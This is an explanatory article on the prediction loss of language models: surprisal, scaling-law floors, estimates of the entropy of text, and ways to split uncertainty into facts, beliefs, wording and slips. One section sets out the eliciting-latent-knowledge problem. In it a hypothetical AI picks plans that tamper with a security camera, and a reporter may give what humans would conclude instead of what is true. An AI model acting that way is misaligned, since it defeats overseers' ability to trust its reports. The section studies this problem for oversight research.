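# What the remaining prediction loss of strong language models consists of

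## Prediction loss and the two things it can reward

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the task with an unfinished sentence about Walden Pond, whose water "is so beautifully ...". The next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", and unlikely to be "refrigerator".

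Training repeats this exercise on existing text. The model gives its probabilities, and the training program looks up which token came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have had a higher probability. A model trained only this way is called a base model (chatbots are base models that have been trained further). Over trillions of tokens the predictions become very good, but some error always remains. Some of it comes from facts the model lacks, some from the writer's beliefs, choices between equally good words, and occasional slips, and some from chance. Nobody knows exactly how large each share is, or which one the next improvement will reduce.

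The score for a single token is its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving adds one more. Suppose a model gives the tokens in "Mozart died in Vienna in 1791." the probabilities below, which are invented so that each surprisal is a whole number of bits.

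| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart | 1/4096 | 12 |
| died | 1/64 | 6 |
| in | 1/2 | 1 |
| Vienna | 1/4 | 2 |
| in | 1/4 | 2 |
| 1791 | 1/2 | 1 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 25 bits over 7 tokens, or about 3.6 bits per token. This average is the prediction loss, also known as cross-entropy. It uses logarithms because they turn the product of the tokens' probabilities into a sum. A total of 25 bits therefore means that the model gave the whole sentence a probability of 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million.

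The model loses only 1 bit on "1791" because it has learned when Mozart died. A model that had not learned this, and spread its probability evenly over 64 candidate years, would lose 6 bits. The 12-bit loss on "Mozart" arises because no text comes before that word and the writer could have started with anything, not because the model lacks a fact.

Researchers mostly use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats instead of bits; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Different models also cut text into different tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher on the same text even if it predicts the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this difference (a byte is one character of plain English). The Mozart sentence has 30 bytes, so its 25 bits come to 0.83 bits per byte, or 0.58 nats per byte.

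*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) scored a range of base models on 96 passages from an August 2026 web crawl. Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, had a loss of 0.395 nats (0.57 bits) per byte. Its 89,485 predictions covered 429,055 bytes, or about 4.8 bytes per token, so its loss was about 1.9 nats per token. That corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 15% for the correct token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss measured, at 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte.

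### The two parts of the loss

No model could bring this number to zero, because the preceding text doesn't settle what comes next. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in some context and q for the model's. Token y turns up with probability p(y) and then costs −log q(y), so the expected loss in that context is −Σ p(y) log q(y). Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) leaves the value alone but splits it in two:

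−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Taking the average over all contexts gives the identity that the rest of the subject depends on:

prediction loss = text entropy + average divergence of q from p

The text entropy, also called the irreducible loss, doesn't depend on q. It is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have given the same context. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

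In the Walden Pond example, suppose the true probabilities are 1/2 for blue and 1/4 each for clear and green, but the model swaps the probabilities of blue and green. The entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits, and the model's expected loss is ½·2 + ¼·2 + ¼·1 = 1.75 bits. The swap therefore adds 0.25 bits to the 1.5-bit loss that even a model with the true probabilities would have.

The "true probabilities" p are the proportions in which text of this kind would continue from this exact context. Nobody can observe them directly, because an author wrote each text only once. They also depend on what the context includes. Adding the writer's name at the top of the page, for example, will on average lower the text entropy or leave it unchanged.

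The perfect predictor also has unlimited computing power, so it can predict some text that no real model can. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Suppose a generator produces a million bits from a 128-bit seed and somebody posts them online. A perfect predictor could try every possible seed against the first few hundred bits and then predict the rest correctly, so the text entropy of the whole string is at most 128 bits. Any model that can be run in practice will have a loss of about a million bits on it, if the generator is as strong as cryptographers believe good ones to be. By the identity, nearly all of that loss counts as reducible, even though no such model will ever reduce it.

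Researchers can measure only the sum of the two terms, so they have to estimate the text entropy indirectly, usually by extrapolating from the losses of ever larger models. Good calibration doesn't show that the divergence is small either. A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70% chance turn up 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a model passes this test perfectly if it ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency.

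### The world and the writer

The loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, and the model can improve these in at least two ways. It can get better at world modelling, which means representing how things are, regardless of who is writing. It can also get better at author modelling, which means representing what a writer believes, intends, prefers to say and gets wrong.

Knowledge of the world and knowledge of what people write often lead to the same prediction. People who give the year of Mozart's death nearly always get it right, so a model can predict the year just by knowing it. But when a sentence about how much of the brain people use begins "Most people use only", the best prediction by far is "ten", because most people who begin a sentence that way believe the myth that we use just ten percent. A model that knew neuroscience perfectly but had no notion of what people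 believe would predict badly here. In a textbook chapter on popular misconceptions, "ten" is again the right guess, but there the useful knowledge is that the author is about to call the claim false.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare the training text to footage from a camera. The camera is the whole process that turns the world into training data, including what people put on the internet and how it is scraped and filtered. Predicting the footage well requires modeling both the world and the camera. They think it implausible, at least for larger models, that a language model represents only one author at a time, because what a person writes depends so heavily on their surroundings that modeling the author alone wouldn't predict much.

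They also expect more detail about the world to bring diminishing returns in prediction accuracy, so a model would represent the writer's immediate environment in high fidelity and distant things more coarsely. All of this is argued from first principles, without measurements. The argument makes a good case that prediction rewards some of both kinds of modelling, but it doesn't establish how much of each, which is the useful thing to know for a model whose loss is already low.

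### What remains and what comes next

What the remaining loss consists of and where the next reduction would come from are different questions. Suppose a file records a thousand tosses of a fair coin as a string of H's and T's. Once a model has learned that the two letters are equally common, its loss is 1 bit per character, or 1 bit per byte. That is much higher than Qwen2.5-72B's loss on ordinary web pages (0.57 bits per byte), but no amount of further training will reduce it.

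Now suppose that after every twenty tosses the file also names a country and its capital. The countries come in a fixed order, so the model predicts their names without loss. It knows some capitals but is unsure of others, and loses an average of 3 bits on each. The coin accounts for 20 of the 23 bits of loss in every round, or 87%, but the model can reduce its loss further only by learning the capitals better.

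The same can happen with real text. Suppose four fifths of the remaining loss on web pages came from authors' free choice between synonyms. Further training might still mainly teach a model facts, because most of that choice might be as unpredictable as the coin, and the learnable remainder might consist largely of facts. Conversely, the remaining loss might include many missing facts, each so rare that learning it would barely reduce the loss, while the model could still easily improve by recognising writers' habits.

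Finzi and colleagues quantify a version of this distinction with epiplexity, the structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Formally, it is the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within that computing limit, and it excludes whatever looks random to such an observer. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. For the coin file, the curve flattens almost at once, so the area is close to zero even though the loss stays high. Their own examples of data with high loss but almost nothing to learn include configuration files full of randomly generated access keys and pictures of animals with the pixels shuffled.

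Epiplexity measures what a model has extracted from the data so far, though, while the next gain depends on the marginal pressure. This is how much the loss would fall if the model learned one more thing, per unit of capacity or training data. The million pseudorandom bits have a huge reducible loss but no marginal pressure, because no feasible step towards predicting them reduces the loss.

### Reading knowledge out of a predictor

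This matters most to people who want to find out what a model has learned by looking inside it. A base model's output predicts what somebody would write, mistakes included, so its answers are a poor guide to what it has learned about the world. The alternative is to search its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. Ideally the search would need no human labels, because humans can't label questions whose answers they don't know. Such a search might find the model's estimate of what is true or its prediction of what people would write. Which is more likely depends on what the model represents and how prominently, which in turn depends on what its training rewarded.

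The worry goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center that is also the source of Hubinger and colleagues' camera example. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks the plan whose footage looks best to humans. Some plans involve tampering with the camera. To forecast the footage from those plans, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, even though the footage shows a diamond safely on its pedestal.

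So the natural idea is to add a second component, a "reporter", that answers questions from the predictor's internal state, and to train it on cases simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this might produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal state into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers on the training cases, so they have the same training loss, and they differ only when the footage misleads people. If the human labellers make mistakes, which are also common in ordinary text, the simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces them.

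Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to get around the labels altogether. They turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with each answer, and record the model's activations on both. Then they fit a probe, a small classifier that maps activations to a probability of being true, by minimising

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

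The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from answering one half every time. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe got 71.2% of answers right, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same. The model may have kept its knowledge while its output was misled, but correctly answered questions had much the same effect, according to a footnote, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop.

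"A person would say yes to this" passes the same consistency test as "this is true". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe tracks it and scores perfectly on the formula above. They then tested probes on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. To each review they attached a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, whom the prompt introduced as an expert everybody copies. The label-free probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. The prompt is contrived, and prominence within one prompt isn't the same as prominence across everything a model has learned, but the probes still tracked the belief of a person in the text when they could have tracked the fact.

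Both signals can exist in one model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a probe that distinguishes what people of a past era believed from what was false for that era. Its direction in the model's activations is nearly orthogonal to that of a truth probe. Even though the truth probe was trained with labels, the paper notes that it may respond to how likely a statement is as text.

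## Irreducible loss: the fitted floor and the entropy of text

For decades researchers estimated the entropy of text by asking people to predict text. Now they mostly train a series of language models of increasing size, fit a curve to the losses, and use the level where the curve flattens as the estimate.

### Estimates from human guesses

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the best-known early estimate of the entropy of English text in 1951. A volunteer read part of a passage and guessed the next letter until the guess was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. The counts carry the same information as the text, because an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order could use them to recover every letter. The entropy of the counts is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text.

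Suppose the volunteer's first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. The counts then have an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. But the same counts would result if the volunteer was certain of the letter 60% of the time and torn between two equally likely letters the other 40%, and the entropy of the text would then be only 0.4 bits per letter. That is the lowest entropy consistent with these counts, so they give a lower bound too.

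With 100 letters of context, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The lower bound holds only if the volunteer always ranks the letters correctly, and nobody does. As Scheibner, Smith and Bialek note in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2026), asking people to bet on the next letter gives tighter bounds, because the size of each bet also shows how sure they are. Thomas Cover and Roger King tried this in 1978 and estimated about 1.3 bits per letter.

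The best open base models now have a loss of about 0.5 bits per byte on web pages, which is below Shannon's range of estimates. The comparison is loose because Shannon's alphabet had only 26 letters and a space, and his volunteers saw far less of each text than a model does.

### From power laws to a floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss falls as a power of each of three quantities: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and the amount of computing power. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents as about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5% and doubling the data by about 6%.

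These formulas have no floor. They imply that a big enough model with enough data would predict every token with certainty, which can't be right for text that people write freely. The formula that most researchers use today therefore adds a constant, as Henighan and colleagues had already done in 2020 for images and other kinds of data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the fitted floor.

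Researchers estimate E indirectly, by having a program search for the five constants, including E, that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Suppose, for simplicity, that data is unlimited and that models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters have losses of 2.80, 2.40 and 2.20 nats per token. The first tenfold increase in size reduced the loss by 0.40 nats and the second by 0.20. Under a power law, each reduction is the same fraction of the one before, in this case half. Further tenfold increases would reduce the loss by 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.20, so the floor is 2.00.

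If the largest model had scored 2.19 instead, the reductions in loss would be 0.40 and 0.21. They would shrink more slowly, and the fitted floor would be 1.96. With a score of 2.21, the floor would be 2.04, so an error of 0.01 in this one measurement moves the floor by about 0.04.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and got E = 1.69 nats per token. Many people have since quoted this number as the entropy of text.

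In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce Hoffmann's fit, which had given E = 1.69. Without the original data, they recovered the losses of 245 models from the colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts, to an accuracy of about 0.01. After leaving out five outliers, they got E = 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. The difference is far too large to be chance, and Hoffmann's team confirmed that it arose because their program had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them. This made the result so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit.

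The correction matters most for the reducible loss. Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their fit predicts that it has a loss of 1.92 nats per token, of which 0.23 (12%) is reducible. The new fit predicts 1.97, of which 0.16 (8%) is reducible. The correction therefore raises Chinchilla's predicted loss by less than 3% but lowers the reducible part by almost a third.

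Very different curves can fit the same measurements almost equally well, so even a perfect optimizer would leave much uncertainty about which curve is right. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the usual fitting procedure on four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. They then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power they predicted for a given loss. Imperfect optimization caused part of this gap, but on an artificial dataset, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. E is the predicted loss for infinite model size and infinite data,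 so estimating it requires extrapolating even further.

The formula isn't settled either. *Skaling* (2026) tests one that combines the size and data terms differently. On Farseer, a large collection of training runs, the new formula's errors on held-out runs are less than half those of the usual formula in most comparisons. A curve with a different shape generally flattens at a different level, so the choice of formula also affects E.

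### The floor for recent web text

The most recent estimate for web pages comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who used 96 passages from August 2026. They chose new pages so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training, and gave each model at most 1,024 tokens of a passage.

The estimate of the floor comes from 28 groups of models in five families, with about 70 million to 15 billion parameters. Each family was fitted with its own power law, but all five shared one floor because they were predicting the same passages. The best fit put the floor at 0.317 nats per byte.

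They then checked how much the floor could change without making the fit much worse. They fixed the floor at a series of values, refitted the other ten coefficients each time, and kept every value for which the squared error stayed within about 26% of the minimum. These values ranged from 0.260 to 0.352. Under textbook assumptions this would be a 95% confidence interval, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat it only as a sensitivity range because it leaves out several kinds of error.

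The top of the range is impossible, because two larger models, Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, already do better than 0.352. The team therefore capped the range at 0.334, which is the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and the lowest that they measured. The reducible share of each model's loss depends on the floor:

| Base model | Loss (nats per byte) | Reducible if floor is 0.260 | Reducible if floor is 0.317 | Reducible if floor is 0.334 |
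|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 24% | 7% | 2% |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 34% | 20% | 16% |

About 5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is reducible at the central estimate, and about 22% at the lowest floor. The last column shows zero because the cap is set to this model's own loss, so the zero is not evidence that the model predicts perfectly.

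The range is so wide because the models in the fit are far above the floor. The largest Delphi models, with 9.7 billion parameters, have a loss of 0.446, which is about as far above a floor of 0.317 as it is below the loss of Delphi models a tenth of their size. If the true floor is lower, a slightly smaller exponent compensates, and the curve still passes close to every point. The same paper shows this with small models that predict one character at a time. Raising their assumed floor from 0.593 to 0.638 bits per byte raises the typical error on held-out model sizes only from 0.029 to 0.030.

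The range doesn't account for error from the choice of these 96 passages. It also leaves out error from the fit's assumption that each family's loss depends on size alone, although in some families the bigger models also had more training data.

Estimated floors can turn out to be too high, and larger models can quickly reach losses below them. For C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of 0.437 nats per byte. On their C4 sample, DeepSeek-V3-Base has a loss of 0.430 and GLM-4.5-Base has 0.417. Their newer fit puts the floor at 0.385. The two models may have seen some of the pages in training, which would have lowered their losses, so these results don't prove that the old floor was above the entropy.

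Researchers can prove that some loss is reducible even if they don't know the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took three Delphi models that differed only in their random seed and averaged their predictions. At 9.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 0.446 to 0.435, so at least 2.4% of these models' loss was reducible. The method can't give an upper limit on the reducible loss because averaging doesn't remove errors that all three models share.

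The floor also affects how much the next model could improve. With the exponents the team fitted at the central floor, making a model ten times larger removes between 36% and 51% of its reducible loss. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base followed the same pattern, a model ten times its size would have a loss about 2% lower.

### Why the fitted floor is not the text entropy

Researchers often describe E as the entropy of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) does so too, and then fits it for diffusion language models, which start from a masked passage and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Their floor comes out higher than that of ordinary models. But the entropy of a text doesn't depend on which model predicts it. If two kinds of model really level off at different losses on the same text, at least one of those levels isn't the entropy. (The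 training loss of a diffusion model is usually only an upper bound on its surprisal, which may account for part of the gap.)

E estimates where the loss of one kind of model, trained in one way, would level off. It therefore includes the loss on anything that such models would never learn at any size, such as pseudorandom strings. It can also include loss caused by a shortage of data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character-level models of increasing size on the same 8.5 billion bytes of educational web pages. According to their fit, the loss levels off at 0.657 nats per byte if only the models grow. For the same kind of text without a limit on data, they use a floor of 0.411.

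Loss also depends heavily on the text, so a floor for one collection is a poor guide to the floor for another. DeepSeek-V3-Base has a loss of 0.53 bits per byte on the pages from August 2026 and 0.62 on C4. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.55 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.54 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on excerpts from the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources.

Sparse autoencoders are a case where the true floor is zero but the fitted one isn't. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs another model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained them on GPT-4's activations, with up to 16 million features. With unlimited features, an autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate feature for every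 possible pattern of activations. The team therefore wasn't sure at first that there should be a floor, but adding one improved their fits substantially. With 32 active features, the fitted floor is about 20% of the error from always predicting the average activation.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, and that the error from this noise shrinks so slowly with autoencoder size that the exponent is close to zero. With an exponent of 0.02, for example, making the autoencoder a hundred times larger removes only 9% of this error. Over the range of sizes that anyone can test, the error looks almost constant, so the fit includes it in E.

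Text may well have parts like this too, such as very rare facts. The loss on them would be reducible in principle, so the entropy of text would be lower than E.

If the loss instead flattens out earlier than the power law predicts, the fitted floor will be too low.

Measuring how uncertain a model is about its own predictions, instead of fitting the curve, does not settle the entropy of text. For three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested, the average entropy of the predictions agrees closely with the actual loss at long contexts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the two numbers are equal for any perfectly calibrated model, so their agreement does not show that the models' probabilities are nearly the true ones.

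### The entropy falls as the context grows

The entropy of text also depends on how much of the text the predictor has already read. Scheibner and colleagues measured this with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the surprisal at each distance from the start of the excerpt, using 30,000 long web pages from C4. This average is an upper bound on the entropy for a context of that length. It was still falling at about 10,000 characters, close to the longest context they tested, with no sign of a plateau. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the decline reflects the text more than any particular model.

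The surprisal on English Wikipedia also kept falling. On poems it was much higher and seemed to level off. The later lines of a poem may really depend less on the distant ones, but Scheibner and colleagues point out that the models' training data could also explain the difference.

Counts of character pairs confirmed the long-range connections without a language model. The test compared how often each pair occurs at a given distance with how often it would occur if the two characters were independent. In C4, characters thousands of positions apart were still slightly correlated.

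Shannon thought that the entropy per character levels off after about 100 letters. Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that Shannon's data also fit a curve that falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of characters already read. If this conjecture is right, the entropy at 10,000 characters should be a tenth of what it is at 100, and it should keep falling toward zero, so someone who had read enough of a text could predict the rest almost perfectly.

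The models' surprisal falls much more slowly than that. Scheibner and colleagues consider their curves for web text consistent with an eventual limit of zero, but a curve that is still falling at 10,000 characters could just as well level off above zero at 100,000.

Scheibner and colleagues describe two ways in which distant text could help prediction. Later words may depend directly on earlier ones, as when a name comes up again. Or the whole text may share some hidden property, such as its subject, which the model identifies more precisely as it reads on. If the hidden property were the whole explanation, the surprisal would level off once the model had identified it. The surprisal has not leveled off yet, so they infer that the entropy remaining when it did would have to be below half a bit per character.

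When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model themselves, its predictions with little context soon stopped improving much, while those with a long context kept improving for longer. Its later gains therefore came more from distant text, although the effect was small.

Scaling-law fits normally hold the context length fixed, so E applies to that length. The floor of 0.317 nats per byte is for passages of up to 1,024 tokens, or about 5,000 bytes. A model that has already read 100,000 tokens of a book could well have a lower loss without contradicting the fit.

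### A source with known entropy

For ordinary text nobody can check these estimates against the true entropy. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, used an artificial source for which they could. It produces an endless sequence of 1,024 different symbols, in which the chances for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A randomly generated table P contains these chances, so there is an exact formula for the entropy per symbol:

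H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ln Pᵢⱼ

Pᵢⱼ is the chance that symbol j follows symbol i, and πᵢ is the share of all symbols that are i. Shin and Kim created sources with different entropies by making the values of Pᵢⱼ more or less even. They trained a transformer with 272 million parameters on 140 million symbols from each source. The table below shows their results for three of the sources.

| True entropy (nats per symbol) | Model's loss | Reducible loss | Reducible share |
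|---|---|---|---|
| 1.646 | 1.686 | 0.040 | 2.4% |
| 5.019 | 5.085 | 0.066 | 1.3% |
| 6.806 | 6.878 | 0.072 | 1.0% |

The model came close to the entropy but never reached it, even though the training data contained nearly all the information it needed. The table P has about a million entries, and there were more than 130 training symbols per entry. For the least predictable source, counting how often each symbol follows another should give a loss within about 0.004 nats of the entropy, but the transformer's loss was almost twenty times as far from the entropy.

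DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has an estimated reducible loss of 0.0165 nats per byte at the central floor, or about 0.08 nats per token if a token has 4.8 bytes. If that is right, the model is about as close to perfect prediction of web pages as the small transformer is to perfect prediction of a table of random numbers. DeepSeek's model is far larger and was trained far more, but web pages are also far more complicated than the table. The comparison is rough, but it's a reason to take the lower floors in the range seriously. Shin and Kim trained only one size of model on the table, so their experiment doesn't show whether a scaling-law fit would have found the right entropy.

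Shin and Kim's experiment shows why a measured loss is a valid upper bound on the entropy only if the text is new to the model. They also trained the model on just 2 million symbols, repeated about 65 times. For the source with an entropy of 1.646 nats, the loss fell to 0.14 nats on the training sequences, because the model had memorized them, but was about 4 nats on new sequences from the same source. The upper bound of 0.334 nats per byte is fairly safe in this respect because the pages are recent, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that recent pages can still contain old quotations and standard phrases.

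### What a single constant leaves open

Even an exact value for the entropy of text would only split the loss into an unavoidable amount and a reducible amount. If the central estimate of the floor is right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base would have a loss of about 2,310 bits on a passage of 1,000 tokens (about 4,800 bytes), of which about 2,200 would be unavoidable and 110 reducible.

The 110 bits might come from eleven names and dates that the model doesn't know, at 10 bits each, or from slightly misjudging the writer's style, which adds a tenth of a bit per token. The floor would be the same in both cases, but the model would have to learn more about the world to fix the first problem and more about writers to fix the second. The floor also doesn't show what the 2,200 unavoidable bits consist of.

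## Facts, beliefs, wording and slips as separate sources of uncertainty

The chain rule from information theory gives a way to divide up those 2,200 bits. Under this rule, the uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about one of them plus the uncertainty about the other that remains for someone who knows the first.

Let C be the context that a predictor has read and T the exact text that comes next. F stands for the relevant facts, meaning how things are outside the writer's head, and M for the message, meaning what the writer wants to get across. Then

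H(T|C) = I(M;F|C) + H(M|F,C) + H(T|M,C)

H(T|C) is the text entropy. I(M;F|C) is how much knowing the facts would reduce the uncertainty about the message. H(M|F,C) is the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who knows the facts. It remains because writers choose their own topics, have opinions and sometimes believe false things. H(T|M,C) is the uncertainty about the wording for someone who knows the message.

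The formula assumes that a reader can always tell from the text what the writer meant. If a sentence is ambiguous, the three terms add up to more than the text entropy. The formula also assumes that facts affect the wording only through the message. A broken E key violates this assumption because it changes the text whatever the message is. The three terms then still add up to the text entropy, but I(M;F|C) understates how much knowing the facts would help predict the text.

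The same rule separates slips from wording. If W is the wording the writer intended, then H(T|M,C) = H(W|M,C) + H(T|W,M,C), and the last term is the uncertainty from slips. The equation holds if readers can tell which words the writer meant to type.

These terms all describe a perfect predictor, which has already learned every public fact that helps. The year of Mozart's death therefore adds almost nothing to I(M;F|C), and a model that hasn't learned it has a higher reducible loss. So "missing facts" can mean facts that a better model would have learned or facts that no model could have learned, and only the first kind can contribute to further improvement. The chain rule also divides the reducible loss into errors about the message and errors about the wording given the message.

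### A worked example

Suppose a travel blog contains the sentence "The museum opened in 1868 and is definately dull." The table gives invented probabilities for four of the things a model has to predict in this sentence.

| What the model has to predict | Source | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year is 1868 | Fact | 1/64 | 6 |
| The writer finds the museum dull | Opinion | 1/4 | 2 |
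| The writer picks "dull" over "boring" | Wording | 1/2 | 1 |
| The writer misspells "definitely" | Slip | 1/8 | 3 |

The total loss is 12 bits, half of which comes from the fact. The word "dull" contributes 3 bits, 2 from the opinion and 1 from the choice of synonym, so not every word can be labeled with a single source.

If the year is on the museum's website, a better model could eliminate all 6 bits of loss on it. If nothing in the context helps predict the opinion, the synonym or the spelling, the year accounts for half of the loss on these items and all of the possible reduction.

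The terms in the formula are averages over many writers, which matters most for slips. With these numbers, seven writers in eight spell "definitely" correctly, and each adds 0.19 bits to the model's loss. The average loss from not knowing which spelling a writer will use is 0.54 bits, and nearly a third of it comes from writers who make no mistake.

### Hard cases

Suppose the museum opened in 1868, but the writer trusts an old guidebook and puts 1886. A predictor with no information about the museum gives each of the 64 candidate years the same probability, so it loses 6 bits whichever year appears. A predictor that has the true year puts most of its probability on 1868. If it gives 1886 a probability of only 1/256, it loses 8 bits. Having the fact has made this prediction 2 bits worse, and all 8 bits come from the writer's false belief. This can happen in a single sentence, although I(M;F|C),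 which is an average, can't be negative.

But perhaps the writer knew the right year and swapped two digits while typing. The text would be the same, so nobody could tell from this sentence whether the error came from a mistaken belief or a slip.

In a detective novel, the culprit's name counts as the author's choice if F covers only the real world, and as a fact if F includes the events of the story. The total is the same either way. If clues in earlier chapters identify the culprit, the name adds nothing to the text entropy, because a perfect predictor would have inferred it. A model that can't follow the clues still has a loss on the name, but this loss is reducible because it comes from poor reasoning.

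A blogger who mentions "my sister Hannah" is stating a fact. If the name appears nowhere else, a model can learn at most how common it is among people of that age and country. Similarly, the date and place may narrow a thermometer reading of 17.3 degrees to a range of a few degrees, but the final digit will still add about 3.3 bits of loss, as a random digit would. A large value of I(M;F|C) therefore wouldn't show that better-informed models could do much better.

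Typos can move from one category to another as the text goes on. If one writer in eight always writes "definately", the first misspelling adds 3 bits of loss and later ones add none, because the habit is now visible in the context. If every writer makes the mistake an eighth of the time at random, each misspelling adds 3 bits. The first misspelling looks the same in both cases, but the model can use it to predict later ones only if it comes from the author's habit.

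Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the chain rule to divide uncertainty differently. One part is uncertainty that more information could resolve, and the other is subjective and has no fixed answer even in principle. With X for the prompt, Y for the desired output, and Cᵣ and Cᵤ for the resolvable and subjective information that the prompt lacks, the share of uncertainty that the prompt leaves open is

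I(Cᵣ;Y|X)/H(Y) + I(Cᵤ;Y|X,Cᵣ)/H(Y)

Hannah's name and the thermometer reading are resolvable in this sense, because somebody could add them to the prompt. The user's preferred style is too, so this division doesn't separate uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about the writer. The formula also doesn't account for random slips, since it is exact only if the two kinds of information together completely determine the output.

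### What a translator adds

A translator works from a message that someone else has already chosen, so the uncertainty that a reader of the original has about the translation roughly measures H(T|M,C). Zoph, Ghazvininejad and Knight (2015), in *How Much Information Does a Human Translator Add to the Original?*, estimated this uncertainty from European Parliament speeches, which exist in both Spanish and English.

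Their predictor was a compression program, since a program that predicts a text well can store it in a smaller file. It combined statistics about sequences of letters with a table of likely word translations, which it built as it processed the text. On 54 million words of English, it needed 0.95 bits per byte when given the Spanish version, while a standard compressor given only the English needed 1.32.

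A team of four bilinguals played Shannon's guessing game on 502 characters of English translated from Spanish, with the Spanish original and a Google translation in front of them. Their guesses gave an upper bound on entropy of 0.51 bits per character, much lower than the 1.61 for people who had neither.

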